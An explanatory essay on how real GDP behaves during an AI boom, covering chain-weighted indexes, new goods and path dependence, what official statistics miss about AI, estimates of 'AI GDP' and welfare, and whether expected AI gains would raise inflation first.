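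Until 1996, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates American GDP, valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. Jones (2002), in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, illustrates the problem with this method using an economy that makes only computers and oranges. Each year the economy produces 10 percent more computers and the same number of oranges, and people always spend half their money on each. At first-year prices, computers come to dominate the total and measured growth drifts from 5 percent towards 10, even though people still spend half their money on oranges. If each good's growth is weighted by its current share of spending, measured growth stays at 5 percent.

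The problem became acute in the mid-1980s, when the BEA began to adjust computer prices for quality and found that they had fallen enormously. In *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, Whelan (2000) calculated that the American economy grew in 1998 by 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 6.5 percent at 1990 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices.

The United States had explosive growth in 1998 if we value each computer at what the same computing power would have cost in 1970, when hardly anyone would have bought it at that price. Official growth for 1998, calculated with up-to-date weights, was just under 4 percent.

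The BEA used to move its base year forward every five years. This improved the figures for recent years but made those for earlier decades worse. Since 1996 it has used chain-weighting instead. It calculates how much output grew between two neighbouring years, once at the first year's prices and once at the second year's, and takes the geometric mean:

growth factor = √(growth factor at last year's prices × growth factor at this year's prices)

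Multiplying these yearly factors gives growth over longer periods. The result is very close to the share-weighted average above.

One drawback is that the components of real GDP no longer add up to the total. Jones points out that investment in equipment and software was about 10 percent of American GDP in 2000 in nominal terms, but nearly 12 percent if one divides real investment by real GDP. If computer chips kept improving, he adds, the second ratio could one day exceed 100 percent. To measure AI's share of the economy, one should therefore divide nominal spending on AI by nominal GDP.

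### A good that doubles every year

Suppose an economy produces computing and care, and people start by spending half their money on each. Machines double the output of computing every year, while the output of care stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, people will buy twice as much computing only if its price relative to care falls by three quarters. Because they buy twice as much at a quarter of the relative price, spending on computing halves each year relative to spending on care.

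| Years since the start | Quantity of computing | Price relative to care | Computing's share of spending | Growth rate of real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 35% |
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 33% | 23% |
| 2 | 4 | 1/16 | 20% | 14% |
| 3 | 8 | 1/64 | 11% | 7.7% |

(A quantity that doubles over a year grows at a continuous rate of 69 percent, so the last column is 69 percent times the share. The BEA's formula, which compares whole years, gives 34, 22, 13 and 7 percent for the first four years.)

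Although computing output doubles every year, real GDP growth falls from 35 percent to under 8 percent in three years. By then, real GDP is 1.8 times its starting level, and it can never exceed twice that level, however long the doubling continues. Measured at the starting year's prices, growth would instead rise from 50 percent in the first year towards 100 percent.

GDP growth in this example depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing and other goods. If it were one, as in Jones's economy of computers and oranges, computing would keep half of all spending and GDP would grow at 35 percent a year indefinitely. If it were two, computing's share would rise to 74 percent after three years and growth to 51 percent. The share of American business income that went to computers fell after 2000, which suggests a low elasticity, though spending on AI data centres has since put upward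 pressure on that share.

The slowdown in the table comes from what people in that economy value, not from a statistical error. People who already have a lot of computing would give up very little care to get more, and the falling price of computing reflects this. The total gain also depends heavily on computing's starting share of spending. If that share were 0.5% rather than 50%, endless doubling of computing would raise real GDP by only 0.5% in total.

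American real GDP has risen about sixfold since 1960. Yet in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth (2021) reckons that his laptop, smartphone and internet connection would each have cost at least a hundred times an average yearly income in 1960, if anyone could have supplied them at all.

To explain the gap, he imagines an economy that makes three units each of apples and brass, at a dollar a unit. A better way to make brass then cuts its price to ten cents and raises output to 15 units, while apples stay the same. The economy has tripled if measured at the old prices, but grown by 36 percent if measured at the new ones. He concludes that over long periods, real GDP growth mostly tracks the goods whose production has changed least, and that its smooth path is almost no evidence about whether AI progress will be smooth. Even after a huge jump in AI, something would stay scarce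 and dominate the statistics, even if it were only paintings by the old masters.

Chain-weighting weakens this argument in the short run. The BEA's formula gives √(3 × 1.36), or about 2.02, so measured GDP would roughly double in the year of the brass breakthrough. Wentworth acknowledges that the agency uses a different method and that rapid growth in one sector raises chained GDP for a few years, until the price has fallen far enough. A sudden AI boom in goods that people already spend a lot on would therefore show up clearly in GDP at first.

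His argument means that the long record of 2 percent growth is poor evidence that electricity or the computer changed little. The record is still good evidence about GDP itself, and the predictions of Amodei and others are about GDP.

Wentworth still thinks that GDP at 1960 prices is the best guide to how strange today would look to someone from 1960. Philip Trammell disagrees. He replies that if someone found a way to make caviar very cheaply and built a car that runs on it, GDP at this year's prices might rise enormously without the world looking strange.

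### New goods under full automation

In the table, care holds back growth because nobody can produce more of it. If machines could do everything, they could also provide care, and this obstacle would disappear. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that GDP might grow slowly even then. Technology that automates everything people make today would probably also let them make new goods, and the output of some of these might grow slowly.

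His example starts with one good, whose output grows by 2 percent a year. Then a breakthrough automates its production and makes a second good possible. For the first 14 years, productivity in making both goods rises by 30 percent a year. People already have enough of the first good, so they put all the extra capacity into the second. After 14 years, they consume one unit of the first and about 66 of the second, at equal prices, so the first takes 1/67 of their spending.

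From then on, output of the first good doubles every year, while output of the second stops growing. Each time people have twice as much of the first good, another unit is worth half as much to them, so they keep spending the same amount on it. Its share of spending stays at 1/67, and GDP grows by 100/67, or 1.5 percent a year. If nobody had invented the second good, GDP growth would have gone from 2 percent to 30 percent and then to 100 percent. People are far better off with the invention, but GDP growth is lower than before the breakthrough.

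In Trammell's example, GDP grows by 30 percent a year for 14 years and ends up 67 times as large before growth slows to its final 1.5 percent. The example is therefore less discouraging for a forecast up to 2040 than the final rate suggests. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows that new goods can eventually hold down growth without preventing a long boom first.

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives another example, which doesn't involve a boom. An economy produces only food, and productivity grows by 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and productivity in performing quartets grows by 1 percent a year. The enjoyment anyone can get from either good in a day has an upper limit, so as food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their money on concerts, until concerts take almost all of it. GDP growth falls from 5 percent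 towards 1 percent. Real GDP is eventually far below what it would have been if nobody had invented the quartet, although people prefer the world with music.

In the August 2026 essay, Trammell extends this to an endless series of goods. Food grows by 5 percent a year, quartets by 5/2 percent, haircuts by 5/3 percent, and so on. In this example, every invention makes people better off but slows GDP growth. If people invent *n* goods, long-run growth is 5/*n* percent, so with ten goods it is half a percent.

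Someone living there might never notice anything odd about GDP. Countries with higher GDP would be better to live in, and GDP would be higher in good years than in bad ones and higher in later centuries than in earlier ones. Trammell accepts that these correlations also hold in the real world. They show that GDP is useful for comparing France with Chad, or 2026 with 1926, but not that, of two possible versions of 2046, the one with faster GDP growth is better or more technologically advanced.

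In Trammell's most extreme example, every good eventually becomes free. Each good's output grows faster and faster until people can have unlimited amounts of it, which happens later for more advanced goods. By the time a good becomes free, people have shifted all their spending on it to goods that are still scarce. Because this happens repeatedly, GDP grows at a constant rate. (The mathematics gives 400 percent per unit of time. If that unit is a century, growth is 4 percent a year.) He compares this to books. Anyone can now open unlimited free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but readers spend their money on new books.

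He suspects that something like this helps explain why growth in rich countries has been so steady. The economist James Bessen has documented that products such as textiles, steel and cars took a rising share of spending while they were becoming affordable and a falling share once people had plenty of them. Ryo Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2023) reaches a similar result in a different way. In its model, a constant number of new goods appears each year, each becomes cheaper as it ages, and people spend little on very old ones. Measured GDP then grows at a steady percentage rate for ever, although neither the number of goods nor the quantity or quality of any one good does.

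Whether new goods grow more slowly than old ones is an empirical question. Semiconductors were once new and grew much faster than concerts. Trammell gives two reasons why a greater variety of goods could still slow growth. Researchers have to divide their effort among more products, so each improves more slowly. And where producers learn by doing, a product they make in small numbers may improve more slowly than an established one. An automated economy with millions of AI researchers might overcome both problems, unless the number of products grew just as fast.

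### Why the order of events matters

Real GDP can behave strangely because its growth depends on the path an economy takes as well as on where it starts and finishes. Suppose some people consume only wine and others only cheese, and the wine drinkers have 80 percent of all income this year and 20 percent next year. If wine output doubles this year and cheese output doubles next year, each good doubles when it accounts for 80 percent of spending, and real GDP triples. If cheese doubles first and wine second, each good doubles when it accounts for 20 percent of spending, and real GDP rises by only a third. In both cases, the economy ends up with twice as much wine and cheese.

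In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell said that for this reason "real GDP is not a quantity". He described two versions of the United States that are identical in 1950 and again in 2025, but in one the iPhone comes out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Even with perfect data, the two could report very different growth over those 75 years.

This problem does not arise if everyone has the same unchanging, homothetic preferences. Preferences are homothetic if someone who prefers one basket of goods to another would also prefer ten of the first basket to ten of the second. At given prices, rich and poor people then divide their spending among goods in the same proportions. Economists can represent such preferences with a function *U* of the quantities consumed that doubles when every quantity doubles. If consumers take prices as given, a good's share of spending equals the percentage by which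 *U* rises when the quantity of that good rises by 1 percent. The share-weighted average of the goods' growth rates is therefore the growth rate of *U*. Since *U* depends only on current quantities, the order in which they grew does not affect total measured growth.

The economy with computing and care meets these conditions. If *A* is the quantity of computing and *B* the quantity of care, both starting at one, real GDP is 2*AB* / (*A* + *B*). With eight units of computing and one of care, real GDP is 16/9, or about 1.8, regardless of how the economy reached those quantities. Growth slows in this economy, but real GDP still ranks every outcome correctly.

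Actual preferences aren't homothetic, since a starving person spends a larger share of income on food than a billionaire does. Trammell and Jones show how limits to enjoyment also make preferences non-homothetic. A hungry person would rather have a full meal than a crumb of bread and one second of music. If both offers were a million times larger, the person would rather have the bread and the music, because no amount of food can replace the music.

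Two economies that now have exactly the same goods can differ in real GDP because of their histories. Suppose people in one economy invent string quartets, enjoy them for a century and then lose them, while people in the other never have them. Both economies end up with the same amount of food and nothing else. But real GDP is lower in the one that used to have quartets, because it grew more slowly while people were spending money on concerts and fell when the concerts stopped.

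Index number specialists have understood path dependence since at least the 1970s. Most long-run growth models avoid it by assuming common, homothetic preferences, so they can't be used to predict whether new goods would slow an AI boom.

Better data wouldn't solve this. Statisticians could in principle correct the measurement problems that economists often raise, such as GDP leaving out free apps or underrating improvements in quality. But in Trammell's example with two goods, the second good goes on sale at exactly the price at which nobody yet wants it, so statisticians overlook nothing when it arrives, and GDP growth still falls to 1.5 percent.

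In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell explains why correcting inflation for new goods can also fail. The economist William Nordhaus proposed valuing a new product by the extra income people would need to be equally happy without it. Trammell imagines introducing the smartphone to a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its members might not accept any number of horses in place of modern goods, in which case the method gives no finite value. Horii similarly asks whether you would choose to live 200 years ago if you could have as large a budget as you liked. Anyone who would refuse values the change since then at more than any sum of money.

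### Is this just Baumol's effect?

Jess Riedel, commenting on Trammell's 2025 post, argued that it restates Baumol's cost disease. Riedel changed the example so that the second good exists from the start, but nobody wants it until the first is plentiful. GDP growth still falls when people begin to buy the slow-growing second good, even without any invention or automation. On Riedel's view, the surprising result comes from an odd assumption about tastes, that people tire of the first good but never of the second. Riedel saw no particular reason to expect AI to change tastes suddenly, so past growth would remain a fair guide to future growth.

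Trammell was happy to call the effect Baumol's. But he replied that people who use Baumol's idea to argue that AI won't speed up growth much normally have in mind work that only humans can do. Others can answer that machines will learn to do this work or that customers won't insist on a human, whereas his version doesn't depend on such work. He also argued that it would be no coincidence if new wants and rapid automation arrived together, because the same advances would produce both. And at 30 percent growth, he argued, people would soon be so rich that their wants could change at almost any point along the way.

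Riedel wasn't persuaded that automation itself would create such goods. The only thing Riedel could think of that nobody could make without full automation, even given unlimited time, was a human artist's painting of the real, fully automated economy. Trammell then changed his title to mention new goods as well as automation. He also offered the example in which every good becomes free, and people have the same tastes for all goods and tire of each one. This example addresses the complaint about odd tastes, but it shows only that the effect is possible.

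Karthik Tadepalli, who estimated the returns to AI software research, argued in the same discussion that new products have usually needed a lot of human labour at first, which is one reason wages kept rising as machines took over older work. If automated factories made the new products of an AI boom, output of those products could grow quickly, and he would not expect growth to stall as it does in the two-good example. Trammell replied that GDP growth can stay steady even if the output of every good keeps accelerating.

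Riedel is right about the mechanism, and as Trammell points out, full automation doesn't rule it out. We can only guess how strong it would be. Trammell wrote in 2025 that he would be surprised if new goods alone cancelled out the boost from automation, and that they could just as well add to it.

### What slow or fast GDP growth would mean

GDP growth could stay at 3 percent after machines become able to do all work, even if the economy had changed a great deal. Robots might be multiplying the output of everything people buy today while spending moves to things that didn't exist before. Slow adoption would produce the same figure, so we couldn't tell from the growth rate alone which had happened.

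GDP growth could also be much faster than simple models predict. If half of spending goes to goods whose output grows by 5 percent a year and half to goods whose output grows by 50 percent, GDP grows by 27.5 percent. If people shifted their spending toward the fast-growing goods as they became richer, growth would rise, reaching 45.5 percent when those goods made up 90 percent of spending.

Trammell takes very fast growth seriously, partly because robots could build more robots. Another reason is that machines that did everything 100 times as fast as people could in principle carry out the next thousand years of economic history in ten. If growth would otherwise have stayed at 2 percent a year for those thousand years, GDP would rise about 400-million-fold in a decade. He sees two weaknesses in this argument. Some research has to happen in sequence, however many machines work on it. And machines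 could change the direction of economic history as well as its speed, for example by adding new goods faster than they improved existing ones.

Putting these arguments together, he gives even odds that GDP growth never rises above ten times its current rate. To his one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply permanently limits GDP, he adds a one-in-four chance, in the remaining cases, that growth peaks no higher than that:

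1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

If nothing in fixed supply limits growth, the middle half of his estimates for its peak runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate, which is close to saying that nobody knows. He explains that 25 years of growth at 30 percent a year would open a larger gap in living standards than the one between subsistence and a middle-class life today, and that he has no idea what people that rich would want to buy.

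His even odds are about growth reaching ten times today's rate, which is well above ten percent, so they aren't even odds against ten percent growth. They also cover a peak at any future date.

To keep growth below ten percent over the next 15 years, new goods would have to take a large share of spending very quickly. If automation made existing goods grow by 30 percent a year and new ones grew by only 2 percent, the new ones would need 71 percent of all spending to hold growth to ten percent. The rise of health care was one of the great shifts in American spending, and it took more than 60 years to go from 5 percent of GDP to about 18 percent.

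## What GDP statistics leave out, and other measures of change

New goods can slow real GDP growth even if statisticians observe every price and quantity correctly. In practice, statisticians also miss part of what AI produces. This lowers measured growth only if the missing part grows faster than the rest of the economy. If official figures left out 2 percent of output every year, they would understate GDP but not its growth rate.

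### Free services

GDP counts what people pay, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to measured household consumption, however useful it is. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) report in *Making AI Count* that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and 400 million weekly users. Measured growth is too low while free use spreads. If companies later charged for the same service, measured GDP could rise even though people got nothing new.

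The GDP-B project (the B stands for "benefits") tries to fill this gap with surveys. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026, asking whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers estimate from the share who refused each amount that the average user would want $124.50 to give up the tools for a month, up from $98 in July 2025. Across 115 million users, this comes to $172 billion a year.

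Nguyen reports in *What is generative AI worth?* that the total value had reached $183 billion by July 2026, 58 percent more than a year earlier. Value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the growth since then came from new users.

Half of the users in March would have accepted about $11, so a minority who value AI highly account for most of the average. The estimate may be too low because 12 percent refused even $500, and the calculation excludes any value above that. It may also be too high because nobody actually had to give anything up.

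Counting the year's increase of $67 billion, about 0.2 percent of American GDP, would have raised growth by about 0.2 percentage points. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that, among earlier digital products, Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 points a year to welfare growth and better smartphones added about 0.63 points.

### AI at home in place of bought services

Suppose a family pays an accountant $300 to prepare its tax return, and the next year prepares it with a free AI tool. GDP falls by $300, although the family still has its tax return. If the family spends the money on something else and the accountant finds other clients, GDP recovers, but it still doesn't include the return made at home. Either way, measured growth is too low. Coyle and Poquiz expect similar effects from legal advice and chatbots that tell patients whether they need a doctor.

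The economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura call such changes "output-saving", because people get more benefit from each dollar they spend. In *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet* (2017), they propose an expanded GDP that adds to ordinary GDP what consumers would be willing to pay for these improvements. Trammell describes it as a way to include home production, such as cooking, which counts in GDP when a restaurant does it but not when a family does.

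Some statistical agencies already publish separate accounts of unpaid housework. Coyle and Poquiz point out that the agencies value this work at what a paid worker would charge and assume that people do it. If a robot halved the hours a family spent cleaning, the account would show half as much cleaning, even if the house were just as clean. Coyle and Poquiz therefore want agencies to measure household machines as a form of capital.

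Growth can also look faster than it is when unpaid work at home becomes paid work. When parents take paid jobs and buy the childcare they used to provide themselves, GDP counts the childcare as new output.

### Quality that price indexes miss

To separate price changes from real growth, statisticians have to decide how much better each product has become. Suppose an AI subscription costs $20 a month two years in a row but is twice as good in the second year. A price index that fully accounted for the improvement would fall by half, so real output per subscriber would double. If the index tracked only the subscription price, measured real output per subscriber would not grow.

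AI makes this error likely. According to Brookings' *Counting AI*, companies often add AI features to existing software without changing its price, and software price indexes are often too coarse or slow to capture the improvement. Coyle and Poquiz add that statisticians can adjust for quality more easily when a product, such as a car, has visible and fairly stable features. But AI services change constantly, and sellers may charge each customer a different price.

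The problem is worse where statistical agencies measure output by its cost, as they often do for public services. If AI lets a government office handle the same cases with fewer staff, its measured output can fall. Better diagnoses at a lower cost could likewise appear as a decline in health care output.

Quality improvements that price indexes miss can add up to a lot over a century. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* reports on a new study of American goods consumption from 1900 to 1990. Consumption rose 10.3-fold (2.6 percent a year) using existing price indexes, but 39-fold (4.2 percent a year) using the study's adjustment for quality. The study covers only goods, but it suggests that an error of one or two points a year is possible in a large part of the economy.

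If statisticians have always missed this much, however, official figures would still show most of an acceleration unless AI made the error larger. When productivity growth slowed after the mid-2000s, economists checked whether the error had grown, and concluded that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the slowdown.

### AI that firms buy or build

GDP includes only final products, because counting both bread and the flour used to make it would count the flour twice. When a law firm pays for AI, the payment is part of the cost of its legal services. If the AI helps the firm serve twice as many families, GDP includes the additional services. If the firm's clients are other firms, GDP includes the gain only when those firms sell more or better products.

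This treatment doesn't by itself bias measured growth, but the statistics can miss the gain if price indexes miss an improvement in the final product. It also makes AI's effect hard to trace. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* notes that the American accounts have no line for AI. In British surveys from 2023 and 2024, about a fifth of firms used or tested AI, but the surveys didn't record how much AI firms bought. Coyle and Poquiz compare this to the Industrial Revolution, when tables of what industries bought from each other would have shown more steam engines and cotton, but not the rise of the factory.

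Firms also build AI tools, collect data and redesign their work around AI. Brookings says accountants treat most of this spending as a running cost, although it should raise output for years. GDP therefore misses the investment when firms make it but includes the extra output later, so measured growth is too low at first and too high afterwards.

Goldman Sachs analysts estimated in 2025 that AI had added about $160 billion to American output since 2022, but that official figures recorded only $45 billion of it (Slashdot, *AI's Economic Boost Isn't Showing Up in US GDP, Goldman Says*, 2025). The missing $115 billion is about half a percent of GDP, or less than 0.2 percentage points of growth a year.

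Since 2025, the System of National Accounts, the international rules for national accounts, has listed AI as a separate type of software and treated data as an asset. Statistical agencies are to value data at its production cost plus a mark-up for expected profits. Coyle and Poquiz accept that this is the most practical method for now but see several problems. The value of training data depends on what the resulting AI can do, which may have little to do with the cost of collecting the data. If AI makes a film for almost nothing, valuing the film by cost makes it almost worthless in the accounts, even if millions of people watch it. And when data centres in several countries run one AI system, it is unclear which country's capital stock has grown.

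### An estimate of "AI GDP"

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) imagine that all American data centres and AI laboratories stand on an island that imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. "AI GDP" is what the island produces minus what it imports. They estimate the amount of computing from data centres' electricity use, value it at the rental price of chips, and assume that half of it trains or improves models and half runs them for users. For 2025, they estimate $110 billion of training and $164 billion of AI services. Subtracting $23 billion for electricity and labour gives an AI GDP of $251 billion.

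To adjust for quality, they track the lowest price at which users can buy a given level of performance on standard tests. The price of a given amount of text falls by about 97 percent a year, but models also write longer answers, so the effective price falls by 94 percent. A dollar therefore buys about 16 times as much AI as it did a year earlier. For training, they assume that better algorithms triple what a given amount of computing can achieve each year. With these adjustments, real AI GDP grew by 2,658 percent in 2025, to almost 28 times its 2024 level.

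| American AI sector | 2025 compared with 2024 |
|---|---|
| Spending on electricity | 2.0 times |
| Spending on computing | 2.4 times |
| Physical computing power | 3.1 times |
| Quality-adjusted AI production | 24 times |
| Quality-adjusted AI GDP | 28 times |

AI GDP was about 0.8 percent of American GDP in 2025. Multiplying that share by 2,658 percent gives 21 percentage points of additional growth, which would imply an economic boom in 2025 that nobody observed. The calculation is flawed in the same way as valuing the computers of 1998 at 1970 prices.

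If AI's price falls as its quantity rises, so that its share of spending stays at 0.8 percent, each doubling of AI output adds about 0.55 percentage points to GDP (0.8 times the natural logarithm of 2). A 28-fold rise is a little less than five doublings, so it adds about 2.7 points. Korinek and McKelvey give an upper bound of 2 points for 2024 and 4 for 2025.

Even these figures assume that the whole improvement in AI reaches final products. Firms buy much of AI's output as an input to their own work, and an AI that is 16 times cheaper doesn't make a law firm's contracts 16 times better. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. Conversable Economist adds that more speed and power may be worth little to users beyond a certain point.

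The GDP-B surveys support these doubts. Quality-adjusted output of AI services rose about 39-fold in 2025, but the total value American users put on their AI tools rose only 58 percent in the year to July 2026. The comparison is imperfect because the periods differ and the surveys don't measure the profits firms earn from AI. Still, the size of the gap suggests that most of the measured improvement has so far been worth little to ordinary users.

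The price index also has a flaw that works in the other direction. It leaves out the gain when AI can do something for the first time, because a new level of performance enters the index only in the month after its introduction. For many buyers, that gain may matter more than getting last year's abilities at a lower price.

### How much growth could be missing today

By these estimates, free services and unrecorded business gains would each add about 0.2 percentage points a year to American growth, though the two may partly overlap. The effect of quality improvements that the statistics miss is much less certain. The 2.7 points from the AI GDP calculation are closer to an upper limit than a best estimate. A reasonable guess is that official figures now understate growth by between a few tenths of a point and one point.

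Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that the error is large enough today to change headline growth much. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds only small effects of AI on overall productivity so far. Official output data could miss a larger effect, but the paper also reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which makes a large hidden gain unlikely.

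If American growth were really 10 percent and official figures showed 2.5 percent, statisticians would be missing about $2.3 trillion of additional output every year. That is almost 13 times the value that GDP-B assigns to AI tools.

The gap could widen. If the GDP-B estimate kept growing by 58 percent a year until 2031, its yearly increase would by then equal about 2 percent of today's GDP. But from March to July 2026, it grew at an annual rate of only about 20 percent. Brookings also lists costs that GDP leaves out, such as greater exposure to cyberattacks and losses to writers and artists whose work was used to train the models. Subtracting these costs would reduce the benefit missing from GDP.

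Korinek and McKelvey worry more about a future in which AI replaces workers instead of helping them. The price of AI might then fall more slowly, because buyers would compare it with a human wage instead of with last year's AI. Growth in AI capacity, which now barely affects GDP, could suddenly show up in the figures.

In June 2026, the BEA's director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year (Arora 2026). Britain's Office for National Statistics is compiling a separate account for AI, which it describes in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. Figures on the size of the AI sector will help, but they won't measure how much AI has improved other industries' products.

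### Energy, physical output and the value of a life

Trammell doubts that any single number could replace GDP, because people want to know different things about the speed of change. He recommends energy consumption as a measure of how fast humanity is using up the resources it could ever reach. Coyle and Poquiz suggest electricity output as a simple indicator of AI use. They cite forecasts that power demand from American data centres will grow by 7 to 18 percent a year until 2030. But energy use is a poor measure of what AI can do. In 2025, the AI sector's electricity bill doubled while its quality-adjusted production rose 24-fold.

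Counts of physical output, such as tonnes of steel, machine tools or robots, are the best guide to whether machines are multiplying. Binder estimates how fast an automated economy could double in these physical terms. A count of one product needs no weights, but an index combining steel and robots would need them and so would share the problems of real GDP.

Trammell tentatively accepts real GDP as a measure of how fast the world feels like it is changing, as long as people's spending on a good roughly reflects how much attention they give it.

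To measure how well off people are, Trammell and Jones use the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,370 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The American Department of Transportation uses that figure. People who die lose everything they would have enjoyed in the rest of their lives, including things that statisticians never priced. Therefore

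value of a statistical life = lifetime utility / utility of one more dollar

where utility means well-being, with death set at zero. Nobody can observe the utility of a dollar, but economists can infer its growth from how people save. Suppose people earn 5 percent interest and discount the future by 1 percent a year. If they are content with their savings, an extra dollar must be losing about 4 percent of its usefulness to them each year, through inflation or because they are getting richer. Otherwise they would save more. This gives

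growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + discount rate − interest rate

The formula doesn't use a price index, so new goods and unmeasured quality improvements don't distort it. From 1940 to 2024, the value of a statistical life in the United States grew by 6.0 percent a year. With a discount rate of 1 percent and an average interest rate of 4.7 percent, lifetime utility grew by 2.3 percent a year, or about sevenfold in total. A different estimate of the value of a life gives a fivefold rise. Conventional calculations based on consumption give roughly a doubling.

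The result depends heavily on the interest rate. In their working paper, Trammell and Jones use the rate on short-term government debt plus one percentage point. They calculate that if the right rate is four points above that on government debt, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even with their preferred rate, lifetime utility falls by 0.5 percent a year since 1980 in the version with the sevenfold rise. That is hard to believe of a period that brought the internet, the smartphone and longer lives. It may reflect poor data, because this version joins older estimates of the value of a life to a single official figure for 2024.

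An AI boom could make the choice of interest rate even more important. If the rate rose to 10 percent, the index would show people becoming worse off unless the value of a statistical life grew by more than 9 percent a year.

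## Whether an AI boom raises inflation before it raises output

If people believe AI will soon make them much richer, some will start spending before it does. Households save less, and companies order machines and buildings for the boom they expect. The extra output doesn't exist yet, so households and companies compete for what the economy already produces, and prices rise. The central bank then raises interest rates, which may slow the investment required for the boom. On this argument, an AI boom would first bring inflation and high interest rates, which might keep growth from ever reaching ten percent.

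### Potential output as a speed limit

Potential output is the most an economy can produce without raising inflation. Suppose a country's potential output is $100 billion at today's prices, and people try to spend $104 billion. Firms can pay for overtime and run machines harder for a while, but they also have to outbid each other for workers and materials, so wages and prices rise.

Suppose new machines raise what the country can produce by 10 percent within a year, and spending rises by 12 percent. Output can then grow by 10 percent while prices rise by a little under 2 percent, close to what most central banks aim for. Economists sometimes call the growth of potential output the economy's speed limit, and in the United States it is now roughly 2 percent a year. In this example it has risen to 10 percent, so growth of 10 percent causes no more inflation than growth of 2 percent does today.

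A rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 shows what this means for interest rates:

policy rate = natural rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The natural rate is the inflation-adjusted interest rate at which spending matches potential output. The output gap is the percentage by which actual output exceeds potential. If the natural rate is 1 percent, inflation is 2 percent and the output gap is zero, the rule gives a policy rate of 3 percent. If the gap is 4 percent instead, the rule gives 5 percent. The growth rate isn't in the formula and matters only indirectly, because faster growth would probably raise the natural rate.

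Nobody can observe potential output. *In Our Time* (2026), the August Jackson Hole speech by Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, says that the Fed sees only economic activity and has to infer what is happening to supply. When growth speeds up, the Fed can't tell at first whether potential output is also growing faster or the economy is exceeding its potential.

### What happens when people expect a productivity gain

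The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) simulates a wave of optimism about AI in a model of the American economy. The model contains households that work and save, firms that hire workers and rent capital, a government and a central bank. Prices and wages adjust slowly. In the simulation, everyone learns that total factor productivity will be substantially higher in four quarters. Economists call this a news shock.

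Households expect higher incomes because of the news and spend some of the money in advance. Firms invest a little more to prepare for the better technology. Potential output is unchanged, so the news works like any other boost to demand. Output and inflation both rise above their normal levels, and the central bank raises its rate.

If the gain arrives on time, potential output rises and inflation falls back towards 2 percent. The Fed can then cut its rate, while investment keeps growing quickly because the new technology makes capital more profitable.

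The economists also simulate a Fed that keeps its policy rate fixed throughout. Output and inflation jump much more at first, and inflation stays above target even after productivity has risen. Higher productivity raises the natural rate, so an unchanged policy rate encourages spending more than it did before.

In another simulation, the gain never arrives. For three quarters, the economy behaves as it does in the first case, because nobody knows yet that the news is false. Then output and investment growth drop sharply. Inflation stays high because potential output never rose, and the Fed keeps its rate above normal even though the economy is hardly growing.

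These results depend on people expecting the gain. If productivity rose without warning, supply would increase before demand did, and inflation would tend to fall from the start. Companies and investors expect a lot from AI, but most households may not. In the survey by Sacher and colleagues, very few American workers expected AI to be able to do most of their work by 2030.

Workers who do expect this might save more, for fear of losing their jobs. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the global economy*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), note that in standard models AI raises inflation at first because households expect higher incomes. They add that the effect could shrink or reverse if households cut spending because they worry about their jobs, or if productivity rises more than people expected.

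The one-year wait in the St. Louis model is also short. If the main gains from AI took five or ten years to arrive, companies would be building for them all that time, and the Fed might have to keep rates high for much longer. Productivity in the model follows a fixed path whatever the Fed does, but the St. Louis Fed acknowledges that higher rates could slow the adoption of AI and lower rates could speed it up.

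### How much the data-centre boom has raised demand

American companies now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the equipment in them. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's large economic model to estimate how this spending has affected the economy. It compares the actual economy with one in which the spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP.

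| Furman's simulation | GDP | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centres and related stock market gains, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data centres, end of 2028, if the extra spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Data centres, end of 2028, if it keeps rising by 0.5% of GDP a year | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

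Furman's estimate of the buildout's effect is small because he assumes that three quarters of the extra spending goes to imports, which don't add to American GDP. The remaining quarter is about 0.3 percent of GDP, which has added a little over a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth since the surge began in mid-2024. The stock market has about as large an effect, because shareholders spend more when they feel richer.

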